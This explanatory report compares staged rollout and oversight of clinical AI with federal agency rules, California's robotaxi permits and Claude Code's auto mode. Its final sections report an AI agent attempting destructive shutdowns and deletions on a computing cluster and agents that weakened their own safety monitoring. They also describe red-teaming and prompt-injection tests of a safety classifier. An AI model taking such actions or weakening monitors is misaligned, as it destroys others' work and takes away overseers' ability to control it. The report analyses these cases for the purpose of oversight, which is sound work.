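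This is the strongest reason to keep stages short, but how strong it is depends on the evidence that the tool helps. In the Saudi trial, fewer patients died with a sepsis alert, while the kidney alerts brought no overall benefit. If the evidence of benefit is good, the hospital should hire a second night doctor sooner. Switching on the alert for the other wards without one would produce warnings that nobody has time to answer, and could delay care for everyone else.

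Waiting is hard to defend when nothing will change in the meantime. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, calls running pilot after pilot that goes nowhere "pilotitis," according to Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* (2024). Stanford tries to avoid this by assessing before deployment whether a tool solves a real problem and whether staff have the time and resources to use it. A good model may still help only 50 patients. A hospital that drops such a tool before the pilot frees its reviewers to work on a more useful one.

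### When the software changes

Suppose the vendor updates the sepsis model a month after the gate. The 600 patients without serious harm were treated with the old version, so strictly speaking the count for the new version starts at zero. But a hospital that repeated every test after every update would never finish testing.

Refusing updates isn't safe either, because the patients and the data change while the model stays the same. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that tested 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields and found that 91% lost accuracy over time. That figure doesn't apply directly to hospital tools, but it shows that an institution can't assume an old model will stay accurate.

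The problem is more manageable if evidence about the software is kept separate from evidence about the hospital. A new version can change the accuracy and number of alerts, so it needs another silent run. It doesn't change whether the night doctor has an hour to spare, whether the ward can return to manual checks or who can stop the alert. If the new version produces about as many alerts as the old one, most of the evidence about the hospital still holds. Nurses' responses may change, however, because a more accurate model may lead them to check less carefully. A fresh sample of alerts after a few weeks would show whether they do.

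The hospital can also agree in advance on which changes need which tests. The Food and Drug Administration has formalized this for medical devices with "predetermined change control plans", in which manufacturers describe planned updates in advance. For its own tools, a hospital might accept a change of color without testing, require a silent run for a retrained model, and return to the previous stage if the software gains the authority to order antibiotics. The hospital may not know there is anything to test unless the vendor points it out, and Joyce and colleagues want vendors to highlight any change that could affect safety.

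Updates are a bigger problem for randomized trials, which can take years. Fosset and colleagues suggest continuously monitoring accuracy and patients' outcomes, with rules for when a worrying signal should lead to a formal trial, but emphasize that monitoring can't replace the trial.

### Small hospitals and low-risk tools

A gate with nine criteria takes a lot of work. At Bryan Health, one of the health systems that Joyce and colleagues describe, five specialist groups each wrote a 12-question assessment, so a full review involves 60 questions. A hospital with 25 beds and two IT staff can't do that for every tool. Michelle Mello, who helped design Stanford's assessment, told Stanford HAI that people are "just not going to do it" if a process is unworkable.

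First, most tools don't need a full gate. Bryan Health starts by sorting out which proposals do. Shah told Becker's Hospital Review that Stanford wouldn't use its full assessment for AI that transcribes a Zoom meeting. Tools like that probably need only a named owner, an off switch and an occasional look at users' complaints.

Institutions can misjudge which tools are low-risk. An AI scribe looks like office software, but the pilot of AI note-taking found potentially serious errors in one note in 19. Utah's approach of requiring more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm is a better guide than the type of software. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI for gallbladder surgery, similarly calls for stronger evidence the closer the output comes to an irreversible step, such as a cut near the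 bile duct.

The second reply is that small hospitals can pool their results. The American College of Radiology already collects results from certain AI tools automatically and sends each participating hospital a report on its own performance. If 30 small hospitals each follow 100 patients and see no serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm is 3% for each hospital alone, but 0.1% for the average across all 30. Pooling is the only realistic way for such hospitals to learn about rare harms. Every hospital has to count cases in the same way and report how many patients it followed, because voluntary incident reports alone can't give a rate. Analysts also have to examine different kinds of hospital separately, or they could miss a problem like the one in the kidney-alert trial.

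Pooled results can't show whether a particular hospital has a doctor free at night, but the hospital can check such things itself with relatively little work. A small hospital can rehearse switching off an alert in an afternoon and count the night doctor's calls for a week. It can leave most of the work on accuracy to the registry and run the model silently for long enough to see whether its own results differ greatly from the pooled ones.

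*From Principles to Practice* proposes tiers of oversight based on an organization's digital maturity. This is practical, but it could leave patients at the least-equipped hospitals with the least protection. A safer way to reduce the work of oversight is to limit what the software is allowed to do. A hospital that can't review a sample of alerts every month could still display a sepsis score for doctors to consult, but leave automatic antibiotic orders to hospitals with staff to check them.

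## Do the lessons hold outside hospitals?

Most hospitals that use gates do so voluntarily. No general US or EU rule requires a hospital to start a new alert on one ward, although a state can make stages a condition of a particular permission, as Utah did for prescribing software. Some other fields have stricter rules. California requires companies to get a series of permits before they can run driverless cars on public roads, and federal agencies must test some kinds of AI before using them.

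### What regulators ask of hospitals

The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to monitor high-risk AI and to suspend it if it appears dangerous, but these requirements have not yet taken effect. In the US, the Joint Commission, which sets standards for hospitals, recommends local testing and monitoring. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly regulates manufacturers.

The FDA treats some, but not all, clinical decision support software as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's nonbinding guidance, explains that software isn't a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, support a clinician's judgment without directing it, and let the clinician check the basis for each recommendation.

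An alert about warfarin and an antibiotic can meet all four conditions, but a sepsis alarm can't, because it gives a specific diagnosis and the clinician has little time to check it. The FDA reasons that automation bias gets worse when people have to act urgently. For the same reason, it regulates software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours but doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and blood pressure.

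Having time to check the AI's advice is a sensible criterion, but some clinicians at Penda followed unsafe advice, which suggests that clinicians who have time to check don't always do so.

If software counts as a medical device, the manufacturer usually has to satisfy the FDA before selling it, and the FDA can order a recall. A recall is a poor remedy for a sepsis model that works in one city and fails in another, because recalls suit products that are dangerous everywhere. The guidance also doesn't call for each hospital to test a model on its own patients.

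In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. One idea is a "competency assessment", loosely based on how doctors train, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. According to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. This protects patients only if someone does the monitoring and has to act on the results. Few published studies of clinical AI have monitored a model in live use, so the FDA would be relying on monitoring that hospitals have rarely shown they can do.

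The Joint Commission wrote *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit that clinicians founded. The guidance advises hospitals to ask vendors whether they will validate a tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. It also recommends checking tools more often the closer they are to decisions about care, and reporting safety events confidentially to an outside body. Its list of monitoring tasks includes telling leaders and vendors about persistent errors, but not deciding when to switch a tool off.

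Hospitals can now seek certification based on this work. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification. The program is voluntary and doesn't validate individual tools, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A certified hospital could therefore have good procedures and still run a poor sepsis model.

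Under the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must test it before sale and design it so people can interrupt it. A hospital that uses the system must assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works, and suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers patients.

The EU has postponed these duties. The amending regulation, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, took effect on July 27, 2026. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists medical devices in the August 2028 group.

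### Three other ways to set stages

Federal agencies, California's regulators and AI companies divide the decisions differently. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, for example, an automated check replaces most requests for the user's approval.

| | High-impact AI in federal agencies | Driverless cars in California | Anthropic's auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stages | Optional limited pilot, then full use | Testing with a safety driver, testing without one, deployment | Preview for one customer plan, wider opt-in, then on by default |
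| Evidence to advance | Testing, an impact assessment and an internal review | A minimum number of test miles and a safety case | The company's own tests, attacks by outside testers and data from real use |
| Who decides | An official of the agency that wants to use the AI | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles | Anthropic |
| Who can halt it | The agency | The department | Anthropic, or a customer's administrator |

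### Federal agencies

A 2025 memorandum by OMB, the White House budget office, sets the rules for federal agencies. They cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency has to test it and assess its likely effects. Someone who did not help develop the system has to review the assessment, and a named official has to sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system and train the people who operate it. If a use doesn't comply with the rules, the agency must safely discontinue it.

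OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when an agency relies on it to diagnose patients, assess their risk or treat them. A veterans' hospital therefore has to test a machine-learning sepsis model before relying on it, while a private hospital is free to ignore the Joint Commission's advice. The memorandum doesn't count software that only follows rules written by people as AI, so it excludes the warfarin alert and would have excluded the ordering software that lost thousands of orders in Spokane.

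The memorandum exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out where possible. Limiting the number of users limits the harm, so a lighter process for pilots is reasonable. But the memorandum sets no maximum size or length, and hospitals have found some of their worst faults in the first weeks of use. An agency that skips monitoring during a pilot will also have little evidence for its next decision.

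An agency's duty to discontinue a system depends on whether the agency has followed the required practices. If it has done the tests and filed the assessments but the system performs badly, it must take "appropriate mitigations", which may be much less drastic than switching the system off. The requirements have no equivalent of the Philadelphia trial's rule that the trial would end if participants were harmed.

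OMB also encourages agencies to let the official responsible for the mission accept the risk. That official understands the work but may badly want the tool. The official must receive the independent reviewer's comments before deciding, but the reviewer can't block the decision.

The rules have at least survived a change of administration. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace them to a decade of advocacy and show that the Biden and Trump administrations both set minimum practices for managing risk. A future administration could still withdraw them without asking Congress.

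### California's permits for driverless cars

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides on each company's application to test or deploy autonomous vehicles. The latest rules, dated April 28, 2026, also opened the state's roads to heavy driverless vehicles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company has to complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for its intended use. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies face separate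 requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

The required mileage is too low to measure rare harms. If a car covers 50,000 miles without a serious crash, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its serious crash rate at about one every 17,000 miles. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so showing that a driverless car is no deadlier would take more than 200 million miles without a death. Miles with a safety driver are also hard to interpret, because the driver may prevent crashes that the software would have caused. The evidence that the car is safe therefore has to come mostly from the safety case.

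The DMV can suspend a company's permits, as it did with Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

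The DMV sent Cruise back to an earlier stage, in which it kept its permit to test with a safety driver. The Department of Veterans Affairs could not do the same with its first five hospitals, because none of them went back to the old record system. San Francisco still had its ordinary taxis and buses, so Cruise's service could stop overnight without leaving anyone stranded.

Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles without a human at the wheel before that night. Requiring more miles would probably not have exposed the fault, because it took an unusual collision to reveal it. A test that placed a dummy under a stopped car might have exposed it. The DMV's complaint about misrepresentation also shows that an outside regulator depends on the company for much of its evidence.

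A regulator whose only option is suspension may wait too long to act. CDLLife reports that the 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or the weather in which it operates. Hospitals could set similar limits, such as running a sepsis alert only during the day until the night shift has enough doctors.

### Limited releases by AI laboratories

AI laboratories mostly decide for themselves how to stage a deployment. OpenAI, for example, kept its language model GPT-3 behind a waiting list from June 2020 to November 2021. Anthropic has published more of its evidence for auto mode, which gives the same coding agent authority to do more without asking.

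The agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default it used to ask the user to approve each action. In auto mode, a classifier lets apparently safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a preview on one business plan. An administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Large companies still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

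Before that step, Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier. Anthropic then improved it, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Checking a repair on new cases before expanding is good practice, and the veterans' health system failed to do it with Spokane's lost orders.

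Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives many results but no thresholds set in advance, so outsiders can't tell what result would have delayed the launch. Anthropic also sells the product and made the decision itself. Customers have some protection because they can turn auto mode off.

### What happens when people approve every action

Approval prompts are the closest parallel to medication alerts. Both interrupt someone who is busy with something else, and both are usually unnecessary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

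Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Like an override rate, this figure doesn't show whether people catch the dangerous commands.

Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing.) The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Anthropic then ran the same commands past the classifier, which blocked 89%:

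| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

In this test, the classifier alone would have stopped 937 commands and missed 116. People rejected only 6 of those 116, so also requiring a human to approve every action would have raised the total stopped to only 943.

The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is better evidence of fatigue than most hospital studies have, because the researchers knew that all of these commands should have been rejected. It isn't conclusive, since the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk.

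Data from real use are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the modes, and a model graded the sessions. If the safety system is more likely to flag harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's percentage.

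Users have found workarounds too. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. About half of active command-line users have written rules that approve certain commands automatically, and nearly all of them have one broad enough to let almost any code run. A company can count these rules because they are stored in settings files, whereas the hospital's logs did not show nurses' copied barcodes.

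However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. They may read more carefully when they are asked rarely and the question matters to them, which is the hope behind showing doctors fewer alerts. But a developer can reject a plan because they want the program built differently, so the figure doesn't show that people are good at spotting danger in plans. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sensible as long as such reviews stay rare.

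### Where hospitals have an easier job

The hospital lessons about people carry over well, but the lessons about counting cases are harder to apply elsewhere.

Hospitals treat many similar patients and record what happens to them, so a ward can count its sepsis cases and the deaths among them. A federal agency that wrongly refuses someone a benefit may never find out, because the applicant may give up instead of appealing. Coding agents do such varied work that it is hard to say which cases are similar. Adobe uses auto mode to build pages with prices and promotions, while Nuro, a self-driving company, runs research agents overnight. A low failure rate at Adobe is weak evidence of a low rate at Nuro, just as a good result at one of Yale's hospitals was weak evidence of good results at the others.

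Hospitals also know who their users are. Clinicians have licenses and recognized training, and Penda could show each one their own results and coach them. An AI company with millions of customers can't do that for each of them. Licensing doesn't ensure that clinicians stay alert, though, since licensed doctors override most medication warnings.

Software developers have some advantages that hospitals lack. They can easily run a silent trial by letting an agent work on a copy of the code, inspecting the result and throwing it away. Unlike a doctor who has given a patient the wrong dose, they can also often undo a bad change.

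Frequent updates make evidence outdated sooner. Anthropic commissioned an outside comparison of its agent with OpenAI's, using the versions available on July 17, 2026. When Anthropic published the results three weeks later, it noted that OpenAI had since released a new version that could change them. OMB asks agencies to reassess a system after a modification that makes earlier evaluations misleading. But agencies, like hospitals, often depend on the vendor to tell them about the change.

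Another difficulty, which hospitals don't face when predicting sepsis, is that attackers study software to find what it misses. In the same comparison, testers hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude in auto mode. The rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But the testers used 72 scenarios ten times each, and if the repeats add no new information, the upper limit is about 4%. Even that limit assumes future attacks will resemble the ones tested.

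The most serious difference is how much damage the worst mistake can do. A doctor who wrongly overrides an alert usually endangers one patient. Anthropic describes an internal session in which a classifier caught Claude trying to shut down programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and preparing deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.

Suppose a failure like that would cost $100 million, and a company has run 100,000 sessions without one. The upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000, so the expected loss could be as high as $3,000 per session, far more than most sessions are worth. The company could run millions more sessions to bring the limit down, or it could deny the agent permission to delete anything that can't be restored. Denying permission is quicker, and it works even if the estimate of the failure rate is wrong. Hospitals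 similarly let software suggest a drug but not order it.

Any stage that relies on monitoring also depends on the software leaving the monitor alone, but in October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring. Hospital alerts have failed unnoticed for years, but through neglect or accident. A company that deploys agents needs to keep the monitor and its logs where the agents can't change them, and to run regular outside checks that the monitor still raises an alarm when it should.
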